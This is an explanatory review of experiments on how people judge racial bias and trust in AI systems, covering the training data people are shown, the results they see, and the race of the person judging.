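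The experiment also seems to lack a baseline for perceived bias. Chen and Sundar report an overall average of 2.91, and the two groups that saw results would together average 2.90. This suggests that the 146 people who saw no results never answered the questions. But the overall average would be the same if they had answered and averaged about 2.93, and the reported standard deviation of 1.90 is slightly higher than the 1.80 that the other two groups alone would produce. Either way, the researchers published no separate average for them.

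Without ratings from people who had seen no results, the 2.37-point difference can't be read as the amount by which failures on Black faces increase suspicion. If those people would have averaged 1.7, the failures produced the whole difference. If they would have averaged 3.0, the failures raised suspicion by only about 1.1 points, and the perfect performance lowered it by 1.3. People may well begin with some suspicion of a system that reads faces, in which case part of the effect of "biased performance" is reassurance from seeing a flawless system.

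### What happened to trust?

Chen and Sundar also asked people who had seen no results about their trust in the system. They measured three kinds: cognitive trust (confidence in the system's competence and reliability), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (willingness to act on its judgement).

The researchers expected accurate labels to make the training data seem more credible, which would make people trust the system more. Statisticians call this mediation, and estimate it by multiplying the effects of the two steps. Accurate labels raised the credibility of the data by 3.15 points on the seven-point scale. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.21 more points of cognitive trust, 0.46 of affective trust and 0.63 of behavioural trust. The estimated increases in trust through credibility are therefore about 0.7, 1.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

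Those are averages over all three versions of the performance. The next table shows each version separately for participants who had watched a crowd worker do the labelling. The pattern was the same for the other labelling sources.

| Increase in trust through more credible data | No results | Biased results | Unbiased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.35 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Affective | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
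| Behavioural | 2.32 | 1.39 | 1.78 |

After biased results, credible training data had almost no effect on cognitive trust, but it was still associated with higher affective and behavioural trust. Those increases were somewhat smaller than in the other versions, though the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

For cognitive trust, Chen and Sundar also published the estimated level at low, medium and high credibility:

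| Version | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Biased results | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |
| Unbiased results | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |

Seeing biased results reduced trust much more among people who thought highly of the training data. Their estimated trust was 5.62 if they saw no results and 3.66 if they saw biased ones. Among those who already thought the data poor, the figures were 3.37 and 3.53, so seeing the failures did not reduce their trust. People who have just seen that half the training labels are wrong presumably expect mistakes. Seeing a perfect performance, by contrast, offset much of the effect of bad data on trust.

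The researchers randomly assigned who saw accurate labels, but not who found the data credible. Some people are more inclined than others to agree with favourable statements, and they would tend to rate both credibility and trust highly, which could strengthen the apparent link between the two. This tendency would probably affect cognitive trust less, because the researchers measured it with negative statements and reversed the scores. The wording could therefore partly explain why the link was weaker for cognitive trust, but it wouldn't explain why the link disappeared only after biased results.

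The negative wording also changes what "cognitive trust" means here. Chen and Sundar began with a standard questionnaire of 12 statements, but found that the positive and negative ones formed separate groups, and kept five negative ones. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found the same division when 1,485 people rated videos of self-driving cars and chatbots. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so they were strongly but not perfectly opposed. A person can have little suspicion of a system without having much confidence in it. High cognitive trust in the Emotion Reader experiment is therefore closer to low distrust, and the result is that credible training data no longer reduced people's distrust once they had seen the biased results.

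### Did the other kinds of trust survive?

According to Penn State's press release on the experiment, *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, people's emotional connection with the system and their desire to use it "did not go down after seeing a biased performance". The published results do not establish this. They show that, after biased results, trust was still higher when the data was credible, which could be true even if seeing the bias lowered everyone's trust.

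Suppose affective trust rises from 2 to 4 as credibility increases among people who see correct results, and from 1 to 3 among people who see biased ones. Credibility adds two points in both groups, but seeing biased results lowers trust by one point. Chen and Sundar report the equivalent of the two-point increases for affective and behavioural trust, but not the levels of trust in each group.

Across the whole experiment, affective trust averaged only 2.59 out of 7 and behavioural trust 3.06, both below the midpoint, although Penn State also describes some aspects of trust as staying "at a high level". If the people who saw biased results had averaged 5 for affective trust, everyone else would have had to average about 1.4. It is much more likely that few people in any group felt a strong bond with Emotion Reader.

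Before the experiment, Chen and Sundar considered two theories of how people would react when a system with credible training data performed badly. Expectancy violations theory predicts disappointment, because the results contradict a favourable expectation. Priming theory predicts that what people see first affects how they interpret what comes next, so a good impression of the data should protect their trust in the system. The results for cognitive trust look more like disappointment, though people with high expectations ended up no more distrustful than people with low ones. The researchers favour priming as the explanation for affective and behavioural trust, citing Chen's earlier doctoral research, in which people who expected a system to be fair trusted it more even after seeing it show bias.

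They also suggest that participants may have dismissed the errors as a one-time mistake, having seen only four classifications, two of them wrong. They add that participants may have given more weight to the training data than to the performance, because an AI system's results depend on what it has learned. That would be hard to reconcile with the later experiments on skewed training images, in which performance had much more influence. But those experiments asked about racial bias, and the racial mix of a dataset is harder to assess than whether a smiling face is labeled "happy".

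None of these explanations easily accounts for the difference between cognitive and affective trust. If people dismissed the two errors as a fluke, or were swayed by a good first impression, credible data should have kept protecting cognitive trust too. Chen and Sundar argue that evidence of failure affects cognitive trust more because it depends on knowledge and reasoning, while affective trust depends on emotion. That is plausible, but the difference may simply come from how the questions were worded.

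A longer demonstration would help separate priming from the one-time-mistake explanation. If people are excusing a fluke, credible training data should stop protecting trust as the system misreads ten or twenty Black faces in a row. Showing people the training data after the errors would also help. Priming depends on seeing the data first, so if priming is the explanation, the data should protect trust less in that order.

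Chen and Sundar warn that well-labelled data could lead people to trust a biased system "blindly" in their feelings and behaviour, but "blindly" is too strong when average ratings were so low. They also measured behavioural trust only through three statements about what people would be willing to do, and nobody in the experiment had to rely on Emotion Reader for a decision.

Correll and colleagues measured decisions by showing people the model's answer for each law graduate and asking them to predict whether the graduate would pass. Participants who saw the most information, including accuracy figures and details of the training data, agreed with the discriminatory model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. All the extra information was accurate, but almost none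 of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The groups had only 27 or 28 people each. The version with the most information also added several things at once, so the training data may not have been what persuaded people.

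## Why do people judge by the results rather than the training data?

The simplest explanation is that people can see a mistake in a single picture, whereas every picture in a skewed training set can look fine. This fits the experiments well, but none of them tested it directly. Researchers have also suggested that people generalise from a few vivid cases, expect machines to be neutral, and find errors persuasive because they are surprising. They tested some of these ideas and proposed others only after seeing their results.

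### What each judgement requires

A person can conclude that a facial expression system is racially biased from its results or from its training images, but the reasoning differs:

| Step | From the results | From the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | See that a label is wrong | Notice who is missing, or that race and emotion go together |
| 2 | Notice the race of the person in the picture | Know that systems learn such patterns |
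| 3 | Compare the errors across racial groups | Predict which faces the system will misread |
| 4 | Conclude that the system is biased | Conclude that the system will be biased |

Recognizing racial bias from an AI's results takes about as many steps as recognizing it from the training data, but the first step is easier. When a smiling man is labeled "sad", the error is obvious and gives the viewer a reason to look for a cause. In a training set of happy white faces and sad Black ones, someone who checks the pictures one at a time will find nothing wrong, because every label is correct and the flaw is the pairing of race with emotion across the whole set.

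Judging by the training data also requires some knowledge of machine learning. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, interviewed 17 people, 15 of them from outside the field, and found that nine didn't know machine learning systems could have fairness problems. One participant said, "Since it is a computer [program], it should be fair." Even specialists may start from the results. In Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen recalls AI systems that failed to recognise her face and speech, and says she realises a system is biased "often only after a negative experience".

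People who know how systems learn can draw a sound but rough conclusion from training images. Berg (2021), in *Racial Bias in Automated Face Classification Models*, reported that models trained mostly on white faces classified non-white faces poorly, while models trained on racially diverse faces did not. The link between the racial mix and the errors is weaker for facial expressions. It is therefore partly reasonable to give more weight to results, since they are the unequal treatment itself and training data are only one cause of it.

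The Emotion Reader experiment suggests that the kind of flaw matters more than where it appears. Participants who saw training images with half the labels wrong noticed at once. They rated the labels' accuracy 3.64 standard deviations lower than people who saw correct labels did, a difference twice as large as the effect of biased performance on perceived racial bias. This flaw was in the training data, but people could see it in individual pictures. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions about accuracy directed participants' attention to the labels.

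Showing people a sample of training images could mislead them if they check mainly for wrong labels. Chen and Sundar recommend that designers display labelled images before people use a system, so that users can decide how far to trust it. But if the sample showed happy white faces and sad Black ones, all correctly labelled, users might trust a system that had learned to treat race as a sign of emotion.

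### Do a few faces stand for the whole system?

Chen and Sundar attribute the influence of Emotion Reader's mistakes to the exemplification effect. This effect comes from research on news, where readers judge how common a problem is more by the few people a story describes than by the statistics printed beside them. Chen and Sundar used it to interpret their results but did not test it. Their participants saw four examples and no statistics, so the study could not show whether examples outweigh statistics.

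To test this, researchers could show participants examples that conflict with statistics, such as the two failures on Black faces next to a table reporting equal accuracy on 10,000 white and 10,000 Black faces. If the average bias rating stayed near 4, participants would be giving the examples more weight than much better evidence. If it fell to about 1.7, the level among people who saw no mistakes, participants in the original experiment had probably relied on four faces only because they had nothing else.

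A related explanation is that people ignore how a sample was drawn, including how large it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrated this neglect of size in 1974 with two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45. They asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. Most people said the numbers would be about the same. But the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because small samples vary more.

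The other part is that people neglect who chose the examples. Four results picked at random are better evidence about a system than four picked by a critic to embarrass its makers or by the makers to advertise it. The Emotion Reader experiment did not vary what participants were told about how the results were chosen. An experiment could show everyone the same four results, telling some people they were random and others that they were the worst of thousands. Similar ratings in both groups would mean that people had ignored the selection. The near-neutral average in the original experiment hints that at least some participants took into account how few results they had seen.

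Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two cues, because the training images also showed only a handful of faces. If people let a few pictures stand for the whole, an all-white sample should have convinced them that the dataset was all white. These explanations can help explain why two mistakes had such a large effect, but not why skewed training images had so little. People may have failed to notice the pattern in the images or to see why it matters.

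### The belief that machines are neutral

Another explanation for the results of the training-data experiments, which Sundar gave to Penn State, is that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". Those experiments did not test this explanation, but others have tested whether people believe AI is neutral.

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that when decisions produced racial or gender disparities, people were less likely to see the decisions as biased if an algorithm, rather than a human, had made them. They attribute this to a belief that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone. The effect appeared both in the general population and among members of stigmatised groups. In *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) used seven studies to test the similar hypothesis that people assume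 algorithms discriminate less than humans do.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that the belief also led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. The link to stereotypes makes sense, because anyone who is sure that a judgment was impartial has to explain a disparity by some real difference between the groups. A viewer who trusts the system might look again at a photo of a Black man labelled "sad" and decide that he does look a little sad. That would be harder if he were smiling broadly than if his expression were ambiguous.

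Even when people recognise discrimination by an algorithm, they react less strongly to it than to discrimination by a person. According to *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2022), they are less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm discriminates than when an employee does. They also give a company less credit when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduces gender inequality. People may see an algorithm's decisions, good or bad, as weaker evidence of the company's intentions. This could explain both results, whereas a simple belief that algorithms are fair would not predict the weaker credit.

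Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from earlier research that people are less likely to doubt automated decisions when nothing in the context suggests bias. This would explain why participants initially think a system is fair, but not why they see a mistake as a sign of bias and don't see a skewed dataset as one, since they start with the same belief in both cases.

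How strongly a person should suspect bias depends on both her initial belief and the evidence. Suppose a woman thinks that 10% of expression systems are biased, with 90% accuracy on white faces and 50% on Black ones, and that the rest are 90% accurate on both. She sees a system get two white faces right and two Black faces wrong. The chance of that is about 20% for a biased system and 0.8% for a fair one, so the evidence favours bias by 25 to 1. Her estimate that the system is biased should rise from 10% to 74%. If she had trusted machines more and started at 1%, it should rise only to 20%.

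Suppose instead that she sees a skewed training set and doesn't know that systems learn from such patterns. She has no reason to think a biased system is more likely than a fair one to have such a set, so her estimate should stay at 10%, or at 1%. Her faith in machines affects how much evidence she needs, but the two cues affect her estimate differently because of what she knows about training.

Some evidence suggests that people do not trust everything about AI. Chen and Sundar describe their earlier study, presented as a poster in 2021, in which users could not tell racially balanced training data from imbalanced data. The users seem to have been more suspicious of both kinds than of an interface that showed which facial features the system used. If they had simply assumed that machines are neutral, seeing labelled faces should not have worried them. Perhaps they were wary of the people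 who labelled them.

Researchers could directly test whether people overlook skewed training data because they believe machines are neutral. They could show all participants the same skewed set of faces, telling some that software had learned from it and others that a trainee interviewer had. If participants suspected only the interviewer of racial bias, a belief in neutral machines would be a good explanation. If they suspected neither, they probably missed the pattern or thought it harmless.

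### Surprise and mental shortcuts

Chen and Sundar tested expectancy violations theory only as a prediction about trust, but it could also explain why people rely on results to judge racial bias. Most people expect software to recognise an obvious smile, so an error surprises them and makes them look for a reason. They probably have no idea what a training set should look like, so a page of only white faces doesn't surprise them. If this is right, people who are shown a good training set first should be more likely to notice a skewed one, and people who are warned that expression-recognition systems often make mistakes should find two errors less convincing as evidence of bias.

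Chen and Sundar also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. This could explain why trust falls after any errors, but not why people would infer racial bias, since errors spread equally across racial groups should reduce trust just as much.

Sundar's model of how people respond to AI systems, HAII-TIME, extends his earlier Theory of Interactive Media Effects to AI. It distinguishes two routes. In the cue route, something a person sees on the screen triggers a mental shortcut, which affects how they judge the system. In the action route, taking part in what the system does gives them a sense of agency, which changes their attitude.

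The Emotion Reader experiment tested both routes in a different form. Chen and Sundar predicted that seeing an opportunity to label the training images would trigger an "ownness" shortcut, the thought that a system must be good because one had a hand in it. They expected actually labelling the faces to have a stronger effect, through a sense of agency. Neither affected how credible people found the data. They suggest that the contrast between correct and incorrect labels was so stark that nothing else could have an effect.

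For racial bias, the model would imply that a cue is powerful if people already have a shortcut for it. People are familiar with the idea that a system is racist if it fails on Black people, but it takes more reasoning to see that a system will confuse race with emotion if the two are correlated in its training data. This fits *Racial bias in AI training data*, which concluded that the racial make-up of the training images was not an effective cue. But the model does not specify in advance which cues have shortcuts, so it could also have explained the opposite result. The model is easier to test when researchers name the shortcut beforehand and measure whether people use it, as Chen and Sundar did in an earlier experiment.

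### The HireMe experiment

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, the doctoral research that Chen and Sundar later cited in support of priming, reports an experiment with 597 participants. It used HireMe, a mock AI system that rated job interviews. Participants saw bar charts showing the racial make-up of the people in the training images and of the people who had labelled those images. Each group was either split evenly among three races or 92% from one race. Participants then saw HireMe's ratings of candidates, which were either racially biased or unbiased. The researchers also invited some participants to give the system feedback.

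These four variations gave 16 versions, with about 37 people in each. To test one variation, the researchers could pool across the other three and compare about 300 people with another 300. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference (a Cohen's d of about 0.23). Testing whether a diverse dataset protects trust after biased ratings is harder because it means comparing the sizes of two effects, which would have to differ by about 0.46 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

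Diversity in either chart triggered the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut that treats diversity as a sign of fairness. The more people used this shortcut, the fairer they expected the system to be and the more they trusted it. According to a summary by Chen, they also expected it to be more accurate. Because only the charts were randomly assigned, the results can't establish that the shortcut caused these expectations or the trust. People who already view AI favourably may agree both that diversity is a sign of fairness and that the system deserves trust, whichever chart they see.

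Participants saw either a chart with an even racial split or one with 92% of people from one race, so the comparison doesn't show how either chart changed expectations relative to seeing no chart. The even chart may have reassured participants, the lopsided one may have worried them, or both. For example, if expected fairness averaged 5 after the even chart and 4 after the lopsided one, a group that saw no chart might have averaged 4, 5 or anything in between. An average of 4 would mean that diversity raised expectations. An average of 5 would mean that its absence lowered them, and that people recognised a skewed dataset as a bad sign.

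HireMe's "unbiased" ratings labelled every candidate joyful, although all of them had neutral faces. The experiment therefore varied outcome disparity, not accuracy. Suppose three white and three Black candidates all have neutral faces. A system that calls all six joyful makes six errors, and so does one that calls the white candidates joyful and the Black candidates sad. But only the second system treats the groups differently, to the Black candidates' disadvantage.

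This design avoids one weakness of the Emotion Reader experiment, in which the biased system also made more mistakes. Both versions here are wrong about everyone, so any difference in people's reactions must come from how the system treated the groups. For the same reason, HireMe cannot show how people respond to unequal accuracy. It is also unclear whether participants counted the joyful labels as errors, since even trained annotators often disagree about neutral faces, and an applicant is unlikely to complain about a label that helps them.

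Inviting feedback, the test of the action route, had mixed results. It gave people a greater sense of agency, which was associated with more behavioural trust. The invitation made no significant difference when the system was biased, although Chen told Elon University that the researchers had expected it to help most then, because users would hope for an improved version. Asking for feedback made people less willing to adopt an unbiased system, especially if they were white. Chen thinks they took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

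### What happens when people read about the data?

Anik and Bunt gave people much more information about training data than a bar chart would. After their interviews, they recruited another 27 people, including nine with some experience of machine learning, and showed them four imaginary systems. Each system came with what they call a data-centric explanation, a set of questions and answers about how its makers had collected the data, who was in it, what it was suitable for and what was wrong with it. Charts showed the mix of race, gender and other characteristics in the data.

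The explanations for a bail system and a facial expression system contained "red flags". Those for a university admissions system and a speech recognition system described fairly balanced data. Every participant saw all four in random order and rated each system. The table gives the median scores, divided by the number of questions so that all are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
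|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Fairness of the system | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Fairness of the training | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Even with the red flags, though, the median fairness score stayed slightly above the midpoint, so the typical participant did not judge the systems unfair.

In the interviews that followed, 18 of the 27 described the demographic information as the most influential part of the explanation. Twelve said it gave them a clear picture of possible biases in the data. One beginner said the charts let you "immediately spot" whether the data came mainly from white people, men or one country. A participant with machine-learning experience imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by the admissions system. If only 1% of the training data came from Indians, this person would suspect that the system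 had not learned enough about people like them.

Chen and Sundar cite this study as evidence that showing demographics can help users identify bias, and the interviews support that for some people. The ratings are weaker evidence because the red flags included small samples and known problems as well as racial and gender imbalance, and any of these could have lowered the scores. Sixteen participants said that information about errors affected their confidence, and one called a 3.7% margin of error unacceptable for a system that reads faces. Some of the information that influenced people was therefore closer to a report of mistakes than to a description of who was in the data.

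The type of system may also have affected trust. The bail system always had red flags and the admissions system never did, so people may have trusted the bail system less simply because they dislike the idea of software deciding who stays in jail. Swapping the explanations for half the participants would have controlled for this. There was also no group that saw the systems without an explanation.

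In the project summarized in Anik's *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, 15 of the 27 participants did not mention that the demographics revealed possible biases, even though they were told what to do with the four explanations and questionnaires, spent an average of 31 minutes on them, and then discussed trust and fairness in a long interview. The summary nevertheless describes participants as "motivated, capable auditors when given the right information".

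Some people also trusted the systems more just because an explanation existed. Five of the 27 took it as evidence that the organisation was trying to be open. Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, later argued that such explanations can do harm as well as good. Unearned trust is a plausible harm, since a company with a poor dataset could gain trust by publishing details that few users will read closely.

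### Is it better to state the racial mix than to show it?

Anik and Bunt's study and HireMe seem to conflict with the finding that skewed training images did little to make people suspect bias. One possible reason is that both studies stated the racial mix, while the training-image experiments left people to infer it from photographs. An imbalance is easy to see in a chart with one bar at 92%.

A chart of the whole dataset is also stronger evidence than a page of white faces, because such a page can come from a mixed dataset by chance. This assumes that the viewer believes the chart.

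Stating the racial mix of the training data may also prompt people to think about race. A chart that divides people by race implies that race matters to how the system works, whereas photographs of happy and sad faces do not. Participants might then give lower fairness ratings because they understand the risk, or because they guess what the researchers want to know. Companies that published such charts would give their users the same hint, so the effect could be useful even if users understood little about the risk.

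This explanation works better for some flaws than for others. It applies directly to a dataset that leaves out a racial group, because a chart would show the gap. It does not apply to a dataset in which race and emotion go together. Suppose such a dataset has 100 images:

| | Happy | Sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Black | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A chart of the total number of Black and white faces would show a perfect balance. Based on the HireMe experiment, people who saw that chart should expect a fair system, even though this dataset is the most likely to train a program to label Black faces as sad. To see the problem, they would need a separate chart for each emotion, with the bar for one race at 100% and the bar for the other at zero.

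The studies also differed in ways unrelated to charts. HireMe's participants reported how fair they expected a system to be, while those in the training-image experiments said whether a system treated racial groups equally. Without seeing any results, a person might expect a lopsided dataset to cause problems but hesitate to say that the system treats racial groups unequally. Anik and Bunt's participants saw balanced and flawed datasets one after another, which made the flaws easier to recognise.

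Sample size could also explain part of the conflict. If a skewed dataset lowers ratings by 0.2 standard deviations however people learn about it, a comparison of two groups of 300 would detect the effect about 69% of the time. With 64 people in each group, roughly what the training-image experiments would have had in each version, the chance would be 20%. So the two sets of results could differ even if charts and photographs worked equally well.

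Telling people the racial mix could still plausibly explain the stronger response, at least when a group is missing from the data. To test this, researchers could use the same dataset and question for everyone, but show some people only photographs, others a chart of the racial totals, and others a separate chart for each emotion. If the dataset leaves out Black people, those who see either kind of chart should become suspicious. If the happy faces are white and the sad faces are Black, the chart of totals should reassure people, and only those who see the separate charts should notice the problem. If even the separate charts made no difference, it would suggest that people don't know what a system learns from such a pattern, and displaying the data better would not be enough.

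## Does the judgement depend on the race of the person judging?

People who often face discrimination may recognise it sooner. If so, Black participants should rate a system that is less accurate on Black faces as more biased than white participants do. But if an obvious gap in accuracy looks like bias to anyone, the two groups should give similar ratings.

The Emotion Reader experiment had only about 11 Black participants for each kind of performance, too few to show whether the failures affected their ratings more than white participants' ratings. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the failures raised Black participants' ratings by about 1.25 standard deviations more than white participants' ratings. Experiments with other kinds of AI system included more people of colour, but their results conflict.

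### When do people blame discrimination?

The first prediction draws on a framework for how people explain bad things that happen to them, from *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* (Major, Quinton and McCoy, 2002). People are more likely to blame discrimination when they think an event was both unjust and caused by their group membership. A 15-year-old who can't get a driving licence is treated differently because of age, but few people would call that unjust. An applicant whose interviewer is rude to everyone may feel unjustly treated without thinking race was involved.

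People often can't tell whether prejudice caused a bad outcome. A woman who doesn't get a job may wonder whether she interviewed badly or the interviewer was prejudiced against women. Psychologists call this attributional ambiguity, and expect it to be more common among members of stigmatised groups because they know the stereotypes about them. Knowing the stereotypes could also make them more alert to prejudice. But Major and colleagues also review evidence that people play down how much discrimination they face, so the framework doesn't imply that Black participants will always see more bias.

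The rival prediction also has some support. *Neurophysiological and Psychological Consequences of Social Exclusion* describes an earlier experiment in which Black and white students received accepting or rejecting feedback. Students of both races were more likely to blame prejudice when the person who rejected them was of a different race.

### An algorithm that disadvantages you or your friend

Kim and colleagues tested how people react to automated decisions that disadvantage them or someone else. Their 604 US participants (442 white people and 162 people of colour) each thought of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. They then read nine scenarios in which both friends used the same automated system and it disadvantaged one of them. Each participant was randomly assigned to scenarios that always disadvantaged them or scenarios that always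 disadvantaged their friend.

In some scenarios, one friend got a higher interest rate, a lower-paid job recommendation or a more expensive insurance policy than the other. Two other scenarios were closer to a performance disparity. In one, a face recognition kiosk at an airport sent one friend to an immigration officer and let the other through. In the other, a voice assistant misheard one friend more often. The scenarios did not say that race was the cause, but it was the obvious explanation because the friends were otherwise so alike.

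After each scenario, participants rated the outcome and the system from 1 to 7. None of the questions asked whether the system was racially biased. The regression results imply these averages across the nine scenarios:

| Rating | White, self loses | White, friend loses | Person of colour, self loses | Person of colour, friend loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 3.14 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.31 |
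| Trust in the system | 2.84 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| Outcome is questionable | 4.69 | 5.37 | 5.36 | 4.89 |
| Negative emotion | 4.53 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4.19 |
| Likely in everyday life | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 3.96 |

People of colour rated the AI 0.48 points lower on fairness and 0.40 points lower on trust when they lost out themselves than when their friend did. White participants rated it 0.28 points higher on trust when they lost out themselves. Kim and colleagues report that white participants' fairness ratings also reversed, but the increase was only 0.05 points, which chance could easily explain.

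The main test was of the interaction, or how much the effect of losing differed between the two groups. The difference was 0.53 points for fairness (about half a standard deviation) and 0.67 points for trust (about two-thirds of a standard deviation). It was largest for how questionable the outcome seemed. Losing raised that rating by 0.47 points among people of colour and lowered it by 0.68 among white participants, a difference of about 1.16 points, or just over one standard deviation. All three interactions were statistically significant.

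The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Every white participant chose a friend of colour. When that friend lost, white participants rated the outcome 5.37 for being questionable, almost the same as the 5.36 that people of colour gave when they themselves lost. Both groups found the opposite outcome less questionable. For this rating, the race of the person who lost mattered more than the race of the person judging.

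Research on how people recognise discrimination offers an explanation. *The Comparative Status Hypothesis* (Quinn-Jensen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with white American adults. In one, an Asian man lost out on a law firm's funding for law school to either a white man or a Black man. Participants were more inclined to infer discrimination when the white man won. They seemed to compare the case with their idea of typical discrimination, in which a higher-status group benefits at a lower-status group's expense. A white person losing to a friend of colour does not fit that pattern, which could be why white participants questioned that outcome less.

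This can't explain all of Kim and colleagues' findings. Of the participants of colour, 42% chose a friend who was also a person of colour, but of a different race. They too rated outcomes as less fair and trusted the system less when they were the one who lost, though the effect may have been stronger among those who chose a white friend. So being the one who loses seems to matter to people of colour as well.

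Experience could also affect how often people think such treatment happens. White participants thought their friend was much more likely to lose out than they were. Kim and colleagues write that people of colour thought discrimination against themselves was more likely, but the 0.11-point difference was not statistically significant.

The kind of harm mattered too. In both versions, participants were most critical when the system cost someone money through insurance premiums, salaries or interest rates. The voice assistant's errors were among the three outcomes that worried them least, so people may react differently to a misread face than to a decision that costs someone money.

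### Image searches that leave people out

A much larger experiment found no sign that people of colour judged biased results more harshly. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed US participants real image search results and asked them to rate how harmful any bias was on a seven-point scale. The abstract reports 2,197 participants, and the analysis covers 2,179 of them.

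Each participant saw one example from each of three sets, plus a neutral search for "flower" or "tree". In the first set, searches for "doctor" and "professor style" showed only men. In the second, "weddings" and "romantic couples" showed only heterosexual couples. In the third, "babies" showed only white babies and "CEO" showed only white men.

Belonging to a marginalised race made no significant difference to participants' harm ratings in the first and third sets, and in the second it lowered the odds of a higher rating by about 20%. Participants of a marginalised gender had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a higher rating, depending on the set, and those of a marginalised sexual orientation had 1.3 to 1.8 times the odds.

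In the third set, which is the most relevant to race, the odds for people of colour were 0.98 times those for white people, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 1.16. A racial difference as large as the gender difference is therefore very unlikely.

People who reported more everyday discrimination did give higher harm ratings in all three sets. This complicates the result for race, because the researchers estimated both effects in the same statistical model. If people of colour judge the results more harshly because they face more discrimination, that difference would appear in the model as an effect of discrimination, not race. The unadjusted figures show no sign of a large hidden effect, however. In the third set, 62.9% of people of colour and 66.2% of white participants called the results harmful. This comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers recruited extra women and sexual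 minorities, many of whom may have been white.

The link with experience may not be causal. *Understanding stigma consciousness* points out that past discrimination can lead people to expect more of it, but that people who expect discrimination are also more likely to interpret ambiguous events as discrimination. They might report more discrimination in daily life and also see more harm in a page of search results.

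Kingsley and colleagues suggest that people of every race may now be alert to racial bias, though they call this explanation speculative. They read a sample of 108 explanations from participants who had called the results harmless. In 31 of these, participants said the images were diverse enough, often because they showed several races. One participant noticed that most of the couples in the wedding pictures were heterosexual but saw no harm because the couples were of different races. If people check for racial diversity first whatever their own race, white participants would be about as likely as anyone else to object to a page of white babies.

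The question was also about harm, and a person can recognise bias without considering it harmful. Someone could see at once that every CEO on the page was a white man and still call the result harmless because most CEOs are white men. Ten of the 108 explanations described the results as a reflection of society.

### Being misheard by a voice assistant

Race mattered much more when participants experienced the errors themselves. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues had 54 Black and 54 white people talk to what they thought was a new voice assistant, but was actually a researcher playing scripted replies. Each participant made 14 requests, including three to warm up. For half of the participants, the assistant got five requests wrong (35.7%), for example by playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. For the other half, it got one wrong (7.1%).

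The researchers chose the higher figure to match what Black users experience. Earlier research found that commercial speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The match is rough because the experiment counted wrong replies rather than wrong words.

Black participants who heard more errors rated the assistant 4.46 on average, and those who heard one error rated it 5.30, a large difference (Cohen's d of about 0.96). Those who heard more errors also felt more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem and less positive moods. White participants rated the assistant slightly higher when it made more errors, 5.06 compared with 4.77, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their self-esteem also fell, but less than Black participants' did.

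These are reactions to being misunderstood, and participants were not asked whether the assistant was racially biased. They heard only the errors it made with them, so they could not tell whether it worked better for other people and could suspect a racial gap only from what they already knew or had experienced.

Wenzel told Carnegie Mellon University that the researchers hypothesize that Black people face miscommunication and racism more often, and that these experiences build up. The experiment did not test this, or show whether Black participants blamed the assistant, its makers or themselves. According to Major and colleagues, blaming prejudice can protect self-esteem when the prejudice is clear. The fall in self-esteem therefore suggests that many participants were unsure what had gone wrong, although the errors may also have reminded them how widespread racism is.

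Some people do connect such errors with race. In a two-week diary study (*I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, 2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users which of their personal characteristics came to mind when voice technology failed. Six mentioned race, and six mentioned where they were from. Six is a low number for race, given that the researchers had selected people who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke. But nine participants said the technology wasn't designed for accents or slang, which may be a way of talking about race without naming it. Five blamed the way they themselves had spoken.

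### Rejection by an AI interviewer

A more recent experiment did measure perceived bias and had a reasonably large Black sample. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) recruited 113 white and 102 Black people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. A lifelike AI avatar, either Black or white, interviewed each of them for a customer support job and then rejected them, whatever they said.

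Participants then rated how much their ethnicity had affected their treatment. The average was 2.19 out of 5 when the avatar's race differed from theirs and 1.82 when it matched, a fairly small difference (d of about 0.3). Even the higher average was below the midpoint, so most participants probably did not think they had been rejected because of their ethnicity.

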